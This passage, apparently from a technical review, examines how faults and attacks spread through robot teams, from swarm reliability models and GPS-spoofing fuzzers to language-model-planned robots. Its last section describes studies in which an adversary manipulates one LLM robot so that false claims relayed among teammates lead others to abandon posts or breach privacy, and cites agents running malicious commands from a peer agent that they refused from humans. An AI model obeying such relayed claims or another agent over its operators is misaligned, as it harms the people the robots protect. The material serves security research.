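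If the robots keep the same spacing, the area of the swarm grows in proportion to N, so its diameter grows with the square root of N: d = D√N, where D is a constant. Bjerknes and Winfield had also found that larger swarms of this kind move more slowly, with speed v = C/√N, where C is another constant. A robot can fail anywhere in the swarm, so on average the others have to travel half the diameter to leave it behind. The self-repair time is therefore

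t = (d/2) / v = (D√N / 2) × (√N / C) = (D / 2C) × N

The time a swarm needs to escape a partly failed robot is proportional to the number of robots, because a larger swarm has further to go and moves more slowly. A ten-robot swarm took 879 seconds to escape a robot with dead motors, or 87.9 seconds per robot. By this estimate, forty robots would need 3,516 seconds, or nearly an hour.

More robots can fail during that time. Bjerknes and Winfield set the mean time before failure at eight hours, a figure from an earlier study that tracked 13 robots for two years. Since their swarm always recovered from one motor failure in ten but not from two, they assumed that a swarm can tolerate the loss of 10% of its robots, so k = 0.9N. Their reliability figure is the probability that no more than 10% of the robots fail during one self-repair time. For ten robots, the calculation is:

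- The probability that a given robot survives 879 seconds is q = e^(−879/28,800) = 0.970.
- The probability that all ten survive is 0.970^10, or about 0.737.
- The probability that exactly one fails is 10 × 0.970^9 × 0.030, or about 0.228.
- The reliability is the sum of the last two, about 0.965.

In a swarm of forty robots, each robot has an 11.5% chance of failing during the longer self-repair time. On average 4.6 robots fail, but the swarm can tolerate only four, and its reliability is 0.507. The last column of the table shows the same model's results if a larger swarm could recover as quickly as a small one.

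| Robots | Self-repair time | Failures tolerated | Reliability | Reliability if recovery always took 879 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 879 s | 1 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| 20 | 1,758 s | 2 | 0.888 | 0.979 |
| 40 | 3,516 s | 4 | 0.507 | 0.993 |

The last column rises, so redundancy would still help if recovery time stayed the same. The larger swarm is less reliable in this model because it takes longer to escape each failed robot. Above about 35 robots, more than 10% of the swarm can be expected to fail before the swarm escapes the first failed robot. Bjerknes and Winfield find that increasing each robot's mean time before failure from eight hours to 24 raises the largest swarm size with a reliability of 0.9 from 20 robots to 70.

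### How far the result can be trusted

All the measurements come from swarms of ten robots doing one task. The figures for larger swarms are extrapolations that assume a swarm stays circular as it grows, that it can always lose 10% of its robots, and that every failure is the worst kind, in which a robot cannot move but still signals. The reliabilities of 0.965 and 0.507 also cover different lengths of time. Over the same 3,516 seconds, the ten-robot figure would be 0.68 if the swarm never left a failed robot behind.

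The derivation also has a weak step. Its geometry describes a swarm that moves away at its normal speed, but the 879 seconds come from a swarm slowed by an anchor. Most of that time is delay caused by the anchor, and no experiment shows that this delay grows in proportion to the number of robots. A larger swarm might pull harder on an anchor, or it might have more robots near the anchor to be held back.

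Despite the exact figures, Bjerknes and Winfield argue only that any swarm will break down above some size if robots fail faster than the swarm can recover, and that one counterexample is enough to refute the assumption that swarms are robust by default. They limit the k-out-of-N model to tasks that no robot could do alone. When each robot could do the job alone and extra robots only speed it up, a failed robot matters much less.

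Simulations in *Anticipating Degradation* (O'Keeffe, 2025) support this distinction. The simulated robots collected items and brought them back to a base. In an open arena, where each robot knew its own position, ten healthy robots typically collected ten items each. When the motors of six robots wore out, the other four collected eleven each. The team's output fell by about half after it lost 60% of its robots, which counts as graceful degradation. In a second version, the robots had to pass through corridors and could find their way only through a chain of neighbours leading back to the base. Motor faults in two of the ten robots then cut the number of items each healthy robot typically collected from four to zero. With twenty robots and the same proportion of faults, that number stayed at five, so the larger team was more reliable in that setting.

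### Too many robots, even when none has failed

Adding spare robots can also slow a team down. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* describes a model in which each robot becomes less efficient as the group grows, because it spends more time avoiding others. Total output still rises until the group reaches its best size. In a worked example in *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023), 10 robots collect 18 items in 500 seconds, 100 collect 74, and 150 collect 69.

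Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots*, simulated robots that vote on whether a floor has more black or white tiles. When the robots could pass through one another, larger groups made better decisions. When they had to avoid one another, accuracy fell above about 10 to 15 robots, because a robot that stops to turn away from another collects no new samples. The researchers fitted a formula from computing, the Universal Scalability Law, to the results:

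performance ∝ n / (1 + α(n − 1) + βn(n − 1))

Here n is the number of robots, α represents competition for shared resources, and β represents the performance lost to interactions between pairs of robots. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of n, so if β is positive, adding robots eventually lowers performance. The formula peaks at n = √((1 − α)/β), which is about 13 robots for a floor with 52% of its tiles in one colour. The decline beyond that was slow.

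The decline in performance can also be sudden. In *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023) simulated a planned warehouse system in which robots carry bags along overhead rails. At low traffic, the number of robots reaching their destinations rose steadily with the number sent. At about 10,000 robots an hour, a few of the 96 runs jammed and delivered almost nothing, while the rest worked at full capacity. As traffic increased further, more runs jammed, until all of them did. Averaged over all runs, performance would appear to decline moderately, although hardly any single run did so.

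The same split appeared with about ten or more robots when they pushed objects together, and with about 15 or more in a beacon task like Bjerknes and Winfield's. In that beacon simulation, the swarm got faster as it grew to 15 robots, whereas under Bjerknes and Winfield's formula, it slows down from five robots onwards. How size affects speed evidently depends on the version of the algorithm and on how crowded the arena is.

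Kuckling and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which robots move between working alone, sharing space and obstructing one another. For some settings, a team of the same size can be stable in either a productive or a jammed state. If an operator adds robots one at a time, the team stays productive up to a certain size and then suddenly jams. Removing the last robot does not clear the jam, because the team recovers only at a smaller size than the one at which it jammed. Near the critical size, a team can also run well for a long time before it jams, so a short trial might miss the problem. All these results come from models and simulations with no broken robots. A broken robot that takes up space could plausibly push a crowded team into a jam, but Kuckling and colleagues did not test this.

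### Getting failed robots out of the way

Bjerknes and Winfield conclude that a large swarm needs something like an immune system, with which its robots can recognise a failed teammate and stop it from influencing the others. One approach is for the other robots to ignore the failed one. *Bugs with Features* (2025) describes an experiment on collective motion in which 8 of 40 robots were slowed to 30% of their normal speed. When the other robots detected and avoided the slow ones, the group lined up faster and moved in better order.

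Another approach is to shut the faulty robot down, which stops it from anchoring the team but leaves it as an obstacle. This works in open space, but in a narrow space the obstacle can itself be a serious problem. Aina, Bagheri and Goldman (2025) found this in *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments*, using real robots that carried pellets out of a tunnel. Three robots worked in a tunnel wide enough for two, while a fourth lay switched off across the middle. With ordinary collision avoidance, the working robots sometimes pushed the switched-off robot deeper into the tunnel, and they gave up many of their trips.

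Aina and colleagues then had each robot record where it bumped into others. Repeated contact at one spot suggested a dead robot, which a robot on its way home would push towards the exit. Over 30 minutes, the robots collected nearly twice as many pellets as before, although the researchers ran only three trials of each method.

O'Keeffe tested a third approach, repairing robots before they fail. The motors and sensors of his simulated robots wore out gradually. In one version, a robot with signs of wear drove back to the base for repair or replacement. In the other, it shut down where it was and a new robot started from the base. The table shows how many more or fewer items the team collected with early repair. The first figure in each cell compares early repair with shutdown using the same fault detector, and the second compares it with shutdown at the best possible moment.

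| Arena and navigation | 5 robots | 10 robots | 20 robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open, known positions | +64% / −6% | +110% / −3% | +137% / +6% |
| Open, chain of neighbours | −60% / −78% | +109% / −1% | +209% / +3% |
| Corridors, known positions | +76% / −16% | +65% / −1% | +96% / +20% |
| Corridors, chain of neighbours | no result | +950% / +50% | +100% / +16% |

The first figures make early repair look better than it is, because the detector usually raised the alarm while a robot could still work fairly well. That suits a robot that drives home for repair, but wastes one that shuts down on the spot. Teams using early repair usually collected about as much as teams using well-timed shutdown, or somewhat more, and they saved their robots. Early repair helped most clearly in the corridors with ten or twenty robots, where abandoned robots blocked the way. Abandoned robots also caused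 trouble in the open arena, because robots steering around a dead one spent longer near it and were more likely to fail there, making the obstacle larger. Early repair did much worse than shutdown only with five robots that relied on a chain of neighbours to navigate, a team too small for that method. Its robots tended to get stuck at the edge of radio range, and under the shutdown rule each replacement could work for a while before it got stuck too.

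Early repair works only if a robot wears out gradually and can still drive home. It would not help if the motors seized without warning or an adversary controlled the robot.

### What an adversary could gain from an immobile robot

These studies examined accidental faults, not attacks, but their results suggest that an adversary could sometimes delay a team more by keeping a robot active but immobile than by destroying it. In the e-puck experiment, a robot with dead motors delayed the swarm by 551 seconds, compared with 59 seconds for a robot that had failed completely.

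If the inference is right, reliability figures based on accidents would overstate how reliable a team is under attack. In Bjerknes and Winfield's model, the probability that two or more of ten robots fail within 879 seconds is only about 3.5%, because the model treats failures as random and independent. An adversary could cause two failures at once, and when two robots failed at once, the swarm did not reach the beacon in four runs out of ten. An adversary might also choose where the robots stop, and Aina and colleagues found that the position of a stationary robot strongly affects how much it obstructs the others.

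The inference depends on how the team works, because anchoring requires teammates that adjust their movements to the immobile robot. If a central planner assigned the patrol's posts and detected that a robot had stopped moving, it could send another, and the immobile robot would do little more harm than a dead one. In a narrow aisle, a dead robot could do as much harm as a partly failed one. If the patrol is already down to four working robots, losing one in any way leaves too few to cover the gates.

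A partly failed robot is also harder to recognise when somebody is controlling it. *Bugs with Features* tuned its detection thresholds for robots that were slow throughout, so its result does not show how well the method would handle a robot that keeps changing its behaviour. Even for accidental faults that come and go, methods of detection and repair in swarms still need to be developed, according to *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025).

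## How one disturbed robot makes healthy robots crash or stall

A robot can hold its team back while still moving if it reports a false position. Its neighbours will steer by that report, and one of them may hit an obstacle or get stuck, even if all the neighbours' sensors, motors and programs work properly. The robot with the false position may finish the mission undamaged.

### Three robots and a pillar

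Suppose three robots, A, B and C, drive north across a hall side by side. A leads and keeps to a fixed route. B drives 5 metres east of that route and C 10 metres east. A pillar one metre wide stands ahead, between the paths of B and C. Its east face is 9 metres from A's route, so C will pass it with one metre to spare.

B and C correct their sideways positions once a second, using two simple rules:

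- The preferred gap between neighbours is 4 metres. If the gap is wider, a robot moves towards its neighbour by half the excess. If it is narrower, the robot moves away by half the shortfall.
- A robot that is less than 2 metres from the pillar moves away from it by half the shortfall.

B adds up its corrections for A and C. C has only B as a neighbour and does not use A's position at all.

At first the corrections cancel out. B, 5 metres away from C, pulls it half a metre west, and the pillar, 1 metre away, pushes it half a metre east. B's two neighbours are each 5 metres away, so they pull it equally. Then A starts to report a position 4 metres west of its true one, although it stays on its route.

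| Time | A's reported position | B | C | Corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | −4 m | 5 m | 10 m | – |
| After 1 second | −4 m | 3 m | 10 m | B moves 2.5 m west for A and 0.5 m east for C. |
| After 2 seconds | −4 m | 3 m | 9 m | C moves 1.5 m west for B and 0.5 m east for the pillar, and hits the pillar. |

B moved to close a gap that did not exist, which left a real gap that C then moved to close. C never received the false report, and B's own reports were all true.

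B and C responded as their designer intended, moving exactly as they would have if A had really swerved 4 metres. The designer had balanced attraction against repulsion for a leader that keeps to its route, and the false report upset that balance. A smaller error might have done no damage. With an error of 2 metres, C would have settled about a third of a metre from the pillar.

### The first simulations

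In the short conference paper *Poster*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2022) simulated this kind of failure with five drones that had to pass an obstacle on the way to a destination. The drones' control algorithm combined the aims of reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and keeping the formation together. The researchers gave one drone a satellite position that was wrong by 5 or 10 metres, and counted the attack as successful only if a different drone then hit the obstacle. No drone crashed without the false position.

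When the healthy drone would normally have passed within 5 metres of the obstacle, a 5-metre error led to a crash in 76.67% of cases and a 10-metre error in 93.33%. When it would have passed 5 to 10 metres away, the rates were 15.94% and 39.13%. The researchers ran 100 missions with each error, and these percentages fit 30 close passes and 69 wider ones. If those counts are right, about a third of all missions ended in a crash with the smaller error and just over half with the larger one.

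Even those rates are higher than an accidental error would be expected to cause, because a search program chose the timing most likely to cause a crash. But the error can grow as it passes through the team. Some healthy drones that would have passed more than 5 metres from the obstacle hit it after a teammate's position was wrong by only 5 metres. Yao and colleagues had not yet worked out why.

### What the 48.8% figure measures

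In 2023 Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman published *SwarmFuzz*, a tool that automatically looks for such weaknesses, which they call swarm propagation vulnerabilities. The tool first runs a mission with no disturbance. It then reruns the mission with an error in one drone's position, and keeps varying the disturbance until a healthy drone hits an obstacle or the tool runs out of attempts. The researchers tested it on the Vicsek algorithm, which moves a formation of drones to a destination. The algorithm's developers had flown it with 30 real drones. The researchers ran 100 missions for each combination of three team sizes and two error sizes.

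On average, the tool found a vulnerability in 48.8% of missions, meaning that after a number of attempts it found at least one disturbance that made a healthy drone crash. The chance that a random position error would cause a crash is probably much lower. For five drones and a 10-metre error, the tool succeeded in 49% of missions, but a version that chose the drones and the timing at random succeeded in only 8%, although it too could make repeated attempts.

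The other 51.2% of missions were not necessarily safe. The tool reports a mission as resilient when it finds nothing, but a better search may still find something. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) describes a second tool, SwarmFuzzBinary, that found vulnerabilities the first tool missed. The paper also tests the Olfati-Saber algorithm, with which drones explored a square area containing 14 obstacles. The table shows the share of missions in which each tool found a vulnerability.

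| Tool and swarm algorithm | Position error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SwarmFuzz, Vicsek | 5 m | 21% | 36% | 54% |
| SwarmFuzz, Vicsek | 10 m | 49% | 59% | 74% |
| SwarmFuzzBinary, Vicsek | 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| SwarmFuzzBinary, Vicsek | 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| SwarmFuzzBinary, Olfati-Saber | 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| SwarmFuzzBinary, Olfati-Saber | 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

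The higher rates for the Olfati-Saber algorithm do not prove that it is less safe than the Vicsek algorithm, because the two flew different missions. The tool only made Vicsek drones hit the obstacle, so five drones had five possible collisions. Olfati-Saber drones also hit each other, which added ten possible collisions, one for each pair of drones.

### Why larger teams were more vulnerable

The rate rises with team size in every row of the table, and the main reason seems to be crowding. All the teams started within the same 50-metre range, so the larger ones were denser and at least one drone was more likely to pass close to the obstacle. Yao and colleagues found that at least one drone came within 4 metres of it in 20% of undisturbed missions with five drones, 65% with ten and 98% with fifteen. In the five-drone missions where a drone passed within 3 metres, SwarmFuzz always found a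 vulnerability, even with the smaller error.

This suggests that an operator could protect a large team by giving it more room around obstacles. But a larger team with wider spacing is also wider overall, so it might reach obstacles that a small team would miss. The researchers did not vary the number of drones and the spacing separately, so their results do not show how much each matters.

### Why SwarmFuzz found nothing in the second algorithm

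SwarmFuzz found no vulnerability in the Olfati-Saber missions, although nearly all of the larger teams had one. Yao and colleagues give two reasons. The tool predicts which drones influence which others from a graph, a network of points and arrows, based on one moment of the undisturbed mission. This graph did not suit the arrangement of drones in these missions, so the tool mostly tested pairs in which one drone could not make the other crash. The tool also searches in steps, and users must tune the step size by hand. If the steps are too large, the search skips the disturbance that would have caused a crash.

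A third possible reason is that the original SwarmFuzz was built to make a drone hit an obstacle, while the collisions that the second tool found in these missions were between drones.

Instead of using the graph, SwarmFuzzBinary simulates every pair of drones and checks whether disturbing one changes the side on which the other passes an object. If it does, some weaker disturbance may make the second drone hit the object, and the tool searches for it by repeatedly halving the range. The extra simulations make it slower. On the Vicsek missions, it needed about four times as many runs as SwarmFuzz. For an operator, a clean result from one test tool may only mean that the tool did not suit the team.

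### Changing the priorities changes the failure

Unlike the other algorithm, the Vicsek algorithm puts formation ahead of avoidance, so a healthy drone trying to stay near a disturbed teammate can steer into the obstacle, much as C did in the hall.

The Olfati-Saber algorithm puts avoidance first, which replaced crashes into obstacles with stalls and crashes between teammates. It lets a drone stop in front of an obstacle. In one failure that Yao and colleagues describe, the false position drew a healthy drone towards an obstacle, and the drones around it blocked its way out. It stopped, and another healthy drone flew into it. In a second case, one drone veered round an obstacle towards its disturbed teammate and crossed the path of a drone that was exploring.

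All these results come from simulations in which the researchers changed the position in software, with a constant error and no wind. Both algorithms avoid collisions using satellite positions alone, so a drone that can see obstacles might do better.

### False positions in teams without a formation

An error can spread even when robots are not attracted to one another. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems*, published at the 2025 USENIX Security Symposium, examined two navigation methods, ORCA and GLAS. In both, robots heading for separate destinations exchange positions and speeds to avoid one another. Each robot steers clear of the others' reported positions.

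In a search-and-rescue mission with three robots, for example, a false position puts one robot in the path that a healthy robot was about to take past a block of houses. The healthy robot goes round the other side instead, which more than doubles its journey time. The detour is sensible and nothing has hit the robot, but the robot may now arrive too late to help.

The researchers built a tool called Raven, which uses robustness scores to search for five kinds of harm to a healthy robot:

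- a collision with another robot,
- a collision with an obstacle,
- a long delay,
- a deadlock, in which the robot stops moving,
- herding, in which the robot enters an area it would otherwise have avoided.

*Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* reports success rates of 90% to 100% with only a few pieces of false data. Like the SwarmFuzz figures, these rates are for a tool that searches for harm. The harms also vary in severity. A delay had to double the normal travel time, whereas a robot counted as deadlocked if it hardly moved for five seconds. A five-second stall is much milder than circular waiting, which can last until someone intervenes. The evidence is closer to real flight than the SwarmFuzz results, because the researchers tested Raven in a realistic flight simulator and on small real drones as well as in a simple simulation.

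### Hostile drones near the team

A team can also fail when all the positions it uses are correct. *SWARMFLAWFINDER*, by Jung, Ahad and colleagues (2022), presents a tool that Zhou and colleagues later compared RSFuzz against. Like RSFuzz, it disturbs a simulated swarm with hostile outside drones, and it uses the same definition of a failed mission. The swarm's drones correctly detect the hostile drones and move out of the way, and the tool searches for cases where that reaction makes the mission fail.

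The researchers found only four suitable algorithms to test. They started with 73 papers and public code collections, which yielded 46 algorithms with source code. Only 26 of these ran, and most of those were unsuitable, usually because the drones did not really cooperate or because the program had no way to add an outside object. Of the four that remained, one was for carrying an object together, two were for different kinds of search, and one was for search and rescue. The teams had between 4 and 15 drones.

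In 24 hours of testing per algorithm, the tool produced 4,684 failed missions. After removing similar cases, Jung and colleagues counted 42 distinct flaws with 15 root causes, and the algorithms' developers confirmed all 42.

| Mission failure | Distinct flaws | Failed missions | Example of a cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crash between teammates | 15 | 531 | The leader has no code for avoiding its followers. |
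| Crash into an outside object | 13 | 1,112 | A drone avoids the hostile drone and turns into a moving obstacle. |
| Progress stops | 3 | 790 | The team gives a task to a crashed drone and waits for the result. |
| Progress is very slow | 11 | 2,251 | A drone cannot finish its task, but the team waits too long before reassigning it. |

The number of failed missions depends on where the tool searched, so it does not show how common each failure would be in ordinary use. The causes are more informative. The developers of the first algorithm had left out collision avoidance for the leader because they expected it to always fly ahead of the others. In the tests, a hostile drone made the leader move back and push a follower into a wall.

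One stall in the same algorithm happened because the team measured its progress by the average position of all its drones. When one drone got stuck behind a wall, the others flew on, so the average kept moving towards the destination and the leader did not wait. Because the four drones were carrying an object on strings, the whole team eventually stopped. The researchers reproduced this failure, and two of the crashes, with real drones in a laboratory.

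Fixing a flaw could create a new problem. One flaw pulled a drone that was far from its team so strongly towards the others that it flew straight at a wall. Jung and colleagues limited the strength of every pull and made obstacles push harder. This prevented the crash but often left the swarm stuck. The example of the three robots in the hall shows why. If no neighbour could pull a robot at more than half a metre per second, the false report would have no effect, because A and C would still pull B equally. But B would also fail to follow A when A really had to swerve around something.

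Each repair removed the flaw it targeted, at least in another 24 hours of testing. But when the researchers combined all the repairs to the first algorithm, 104 missions still failed, 101 of them because progress stopped. They had to weaken some of the changes before the tool found no more failures.

### Tracing a cause by rerunning the mission

After a crash like C's, an engineer has to find out which influence made the robot turn. Jung and colleagues do this by rerunning the mission with a different object removed each time and comparing the results. The idea comes from the philosophy of causation, in which one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second.

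Let P be a drone's position at some moment in the original run, and P_i its position at the same moment in a rerun without object i. The object may be an obstacle, a hostile drone or a teammate. The distance between the two positions is

Δ_i = |P − P_i|

and the object's degree of causal contribution is its share of all such distances:

D_i = Δ_i / (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_n)

In the hall, C ends up 9 metres from A's route. The table shows where C would have ended up without A, B or the pillar, either for the last second only or from the start.

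| Removed | C's position if removed for the last second | Share | C's position if removed from the start | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot A | 9 m | 0% | 10.25 m | 33% |
| Robot B | 10.5 m | 75% | 10.75 m | 47% |
| Pillar | 8.5 m | 25% | 8.25 m | 20% |

Over the last second, A seems to have had no influence, because its false report had already taken effect through B. A appears as a cause only in the longer comparison. The 2025 USENIX study criticises SwarmFlawFinder for neglecting such indirect effects. This seems too strong as a criticism of the measure itself. In an example from Jung and colleagues, a drone swerves to avoid its leader, which is avoiding a hostile drone, and they attribute part of the swerve to the hostile drone.

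SwarmFlawFinder calculates these shares throughout each mission and uses them to plan its tests. If a test produces a new pattern of influence, the tool makes the next test similar, and if the pattern is familiar, it makes the next test very different. A version of the tool without this guidance found 23 of the 42 flaws. When the researchers confined that version to the area the full tool had explored, it found 33.

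The shares can also reveal when a robot fails to react. Before the leader pushed its follower into the wall, nearby teammates had contributed nothing to the leader's movements, which led the researchers to the missing code.

### Where the measure can mislead

The method needs one extra run for every object removed, so ten robots and one obstacle require eleven runs. This is feasible in simulation but not during a mission.

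Two runs of the same mission can also differ by chance, since a slight difference in timing may send a drone round the other side of an obstacle. Jung and colleagues repeated each undisturbed test 100 times and compared the patterns of influence. The lowest similarity was between 0.75 and 0.87, depending on the algorithm, where 1 is a perfect match. A difference that appears after removing an object may therefore be due to chance. An engineer would have to repeat the mission with and without the object and check that the difference is larger than the normal variation.

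Removing one object at a time works badly when a crash has more than one cause. Suppose two robots both send false positions to B, and either report is enough to make C crash. C still crashes when the engineer removes only one of the two robots, so each looks harmless. If the crash requires both reports, removing either robot prevents it, so each looks like the whole cause. Testing every pair of objects would reveal both cases, but with eleven objects it would take another 55 runs and could still miss crashes that depend on three causes.

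The shares also don't measure the size of the effect. B's share would still be 75% if C had moved by millimetres, so an engineer needs the distances as well. Jung and colleagues describe the measure as an approximation of how a swarm behaves.

### Telling the source from its victims

Healthy robot B has the largest share in both comparisons, although A sent the false report, because the share measures influence on C and B influenced C most. A healthy leader would also get a large share, since its followers would go somewhere else without it. If an operator removed the robot with the highest share, the team would lose a working member and the false reports would continue.

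Correcting the robots' reports one at a time identifies the source of a crash more clearly than removing the robots. If A reports its true position, B and C stay where they are and no robot crashes. Correcting B's reports changes nothing, because they were already true. So A is the source, and B is a victim that passed the disturbance on. This test is simple in a simulator, but after a real crash the engineer needs an independent record of where A was.

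During a mission, the robots could look for a mismatch themselves. At the start, B is 5 metres from A, but A's report implies 9. If B can measure the distance with a camera or another sensor, it can detect the mismatch before it moves. C's measurement of B would match B's report, which suggests that B is being misled and is not the source of the error. One mismatch would not prove that A's report is wrong, though, because B's sensor might be faulty. If C can also see A, its measurement would help to show whether A's report or B's sensor is wrong.

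Some protocols catch a Byzantine robot by checking whether it tells different teammates different things. They would miss the disturbed drone in the SwarmFuzz missions because it sends everyone the same false position, which the whole team accepts. Checks designed for single drones often miss the problem too, since they tend to ignore position errors below about 10 metres. Errors of that size are normal for satellite navigation, and a drone flying alone can usually tolerate them.

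Yao and colleagues therefore recommend checking satellite positions against other sensors, but many drones may not have suitable ones. The USENIX researchers examined 32,190 flight logs from PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, and found that only 0.8% of the drones used vision sensors.

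## How false information spreads between robots planned by language models

A robot can sometimes check a teammate's reported position with its own sensors. Robots planned by language models also send each other sentences, such as "the guard has taken over the north gate", which are harder to check. A robot at the south gate cannot see the guard. If it believes the message, it may change its plan and repeat the claim to others in its own words.

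### Why a robot may believe a teammate but not a stranger

Suppose a stranger tells a patrol robot that the guard has taken over the north gate and that the robots there should leave. A well-instructed robot refuses. But if it mentions the guard's takeover in its next status report, the other robots receive what looks like ordinary news from a teammate. They have instructions to act on such reports, because the team uses them to divide its work. The robots at the gate may therefore leave, although each would have refused the stranger.

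Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it for someone who has none. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) describes a clear case among software agents. Every language model tested ran a malicious command when another agent requested it, even models that had refused the same command from a human user.

Ordinary language adds to the problem because a sentence can be an observation, a guess, an order or an approval, and a language model may mistake one for another. Conventional robot teams avoid this confusion when they send a position in a data field that can only hold a position. According to the survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a robot that receives a claim has to establish who issued it, whether that robot has the authority to make it, and whether independent evidence supports it. Checking the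 sender's identity establishes only the first of these.

### Obedience and infectiousness

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, measured how far this kind of influence spreads. They simulated teams of four-legged robots, each with its own language model, that coordinated by sending each other text messages. The adversary could talk to only one of them, the entry robot. There were three tasks:

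- In a warehouse patrol, each robot had to stay inside its assigned zone.
- In a hospital, the robots had to respect private areas and not misuse their cameras.
- In an escort, the robots had to keep formation around one that carried hazardous cargo.

The researchers ran all three tasks with GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2, and the patrol also with GPT-4o and GPT-5.1.

Their first measure, obedience, concerns only the entry robot. It is the share of accepted requests that the robot carries out, so refused requests do not count. If the robot refuses eight requests out of ten, accepts two and carries out both, its obedience is 1.00. Kimi K2 reached this value in the escort, but the robot may still have refused some of the adversary's requests.

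Infectiousness concerns the other robots, the followers. Each follower i first gets a score

s_i = Σ q_ℓ · a_iℓ · t_iℓ · w_iℓ

where ℓ runs over the stages of the violation, of which a task has one or two. For example, a hospital robot might first enter a private room and then film there. The other symbols are:

- q_ℓ is the weight of the stage.
- a_iℓ is 1 if the robot's role allows it to reach that stage, and 0 if not.
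- t_iℓ is 1 if the robot did commit the violation, and 0 if not.
- w_iℓ is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on who triggered the violation. It is higher if the message came through other robots than if it came straight from the entry robot.

The score is then divided by Z_i = Σ q_ℓ · a_iℓ, the total weight of the stages open to that robot, so that a robot without a camera is not marked down for never filming. Infectiousness is the average over all followers in a team of N robots:

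C = (1 / (N − 1)) · Σ (s_i / Z_i)

Suppose a patrol has one entry robot and three followers, and the only stage is leaving the zone. In this example, w is arbitrarily set to 0.5 for a direct message and 1 for a forwarded one. The first follower leaves its zone after a message from the entry robot and scores 0.5. It forwards the message to the second, which also leaves and scores 1. The third stays and scores 0. Infectiousness is the mean of the three scores, (0.5 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.5.

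### Secure robots in an insecure team

Huang and colleagues also gave each model an individual security score out of 100, based on how well the entry robot resisted a standard set of malicious requests. The table shows the results for the patrol.

| Model | Individual security | Obedience | Infectiousness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.3 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
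| Kimi K2 | 77.1 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 91.2 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Gemini's 0.90 was the highest infectiousness in the study. In the hospital and escort tasks, the values ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. GPT-5.1 had a perfect security score, yet its infectiousness was 0.62. Because w is at most 1, infectiousness in a one-stage task cannot exceed the share of followers that broke the rule. If leaving the zone was the only stage in the patrol, at least 62% of the followers left their zones on average.

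An operator therefore can't infer a team's security from one robot's score. Kimi K2 had the lowest infectiousness but the second-worst security score. However, comparing a robot's score with its team's result does not isolate the effect of trust between teammates, because some of the gap may come from harder requests. The entry robot with GPT-5.1 passed the standard test but still carried out 77% of the requests it accepted during the attack, so the test had missed requests that worked. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give the same robot the same claim twice, once from a stranger and once from a teammate.

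Huang and colleagues traced 832 unsafe events to their sources. The entry robot triggered 320 directly, and messages forwarded by other robots triggered the other 512 (61.5%). Disconnecting the entry robot from such a team after the first violation might be too late, because its teammates may already be passing the false claim on. However, the attack was designed to spread by forwarding, so forwarded messages might cause a smaller share of unsafe events after an accidental false report.

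Of the 832 events, 368 (44.2%) occurred at least three steps from the entry robot, and 86 (10.3%) at least five. The study's text describes these percentages as shares of runs, but its table gives them as shares of events. One bad run can produce many events, so the share of runs with chains of at least three steps could be much lower than 44.2%.

### Why infectiousness does not measure harm

If the entry robot in the four-robot example had persuaded all three followers directly, each would score 0.5 and infectiousness would again be 0.5, even though three followers would have left their zones instead of two. The extra weight for forwarded messages makes sense for studying whether a false claim keeps spreading without the adversary's help, but how the claim reached the robot that left hardly matters to an operator with an empty gate.

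Averaging over robots can also hide the most dangerous one. In an escort with four followers, if only the robot carrying the hazardous cargo misbehaves, infectiousness is at most 0.25. If instead the other three drift slightly out of formation and the cargo stays safe, infectiousness could reach 0.75. The formula has no term for severity, so a wheel over a zone boundary counts as much as a drive across the warehouse. Because infectiousness measures how far unsafe behaviour spread, an operator would need a separate record of what the robots did and who was near them.

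### Three ways to divide the planning

In August 2026 the same group published a follow-up. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, compared three designs, a peer-to-peer one and two mixed ones:

- **Peer dialogue.** The robots' models talk directly to one another, as in the first study.
- **Plan, then dialogue.** A central model proposes a plan, and the robots discuss it among themselves.
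- **Planner with feedback.** The robots report to a central model, which revises the plan. They do not message each other.

The adversary was either an outsider who could talk to one robot or an insider who controlled one. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B.

The study's summary gives one figure for each design, but the figures can't be used to rank the designs because they measure different things. For peer dialogue, 96.7% is how often the entry robot turned an outsider's claim into a message that a teammate then used, in teams without safety instructions. For plan, then dialogue, 97.8% is a score for unsafe actions in one task with safety instructions. For the planner with feedback, 88.3% is the share of possible unsafe actions that occurred in another task, with GPT-3.5-Turbo and no safety instructions.

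Even on a shared measure, peer dialogue is hard to compare with the two mixed designs because they were tested on different tasks. With safety instructions, the outsider's first step succeeded in 92.9% of cases under peer dialogue, 45.5% under plan-then-dialogue and 30.4% under the planner with feedback. Peer dialogue ran only on the patrol, hospital and escort tasks, while the mixed designs ran only on two new tasks. One was a patrol with six ground robots and three drones. In the other, eight robots matched items with carriers and had to inspect both before a handover. The lower rates may partly reflect these tasks, since the handover task requires evidence that the three peer dialogue tasks do not.

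The table directly compares the two mixed designs by their mean number of distinct unsafe actions over five runs, with an outsider and safety instructions in place.

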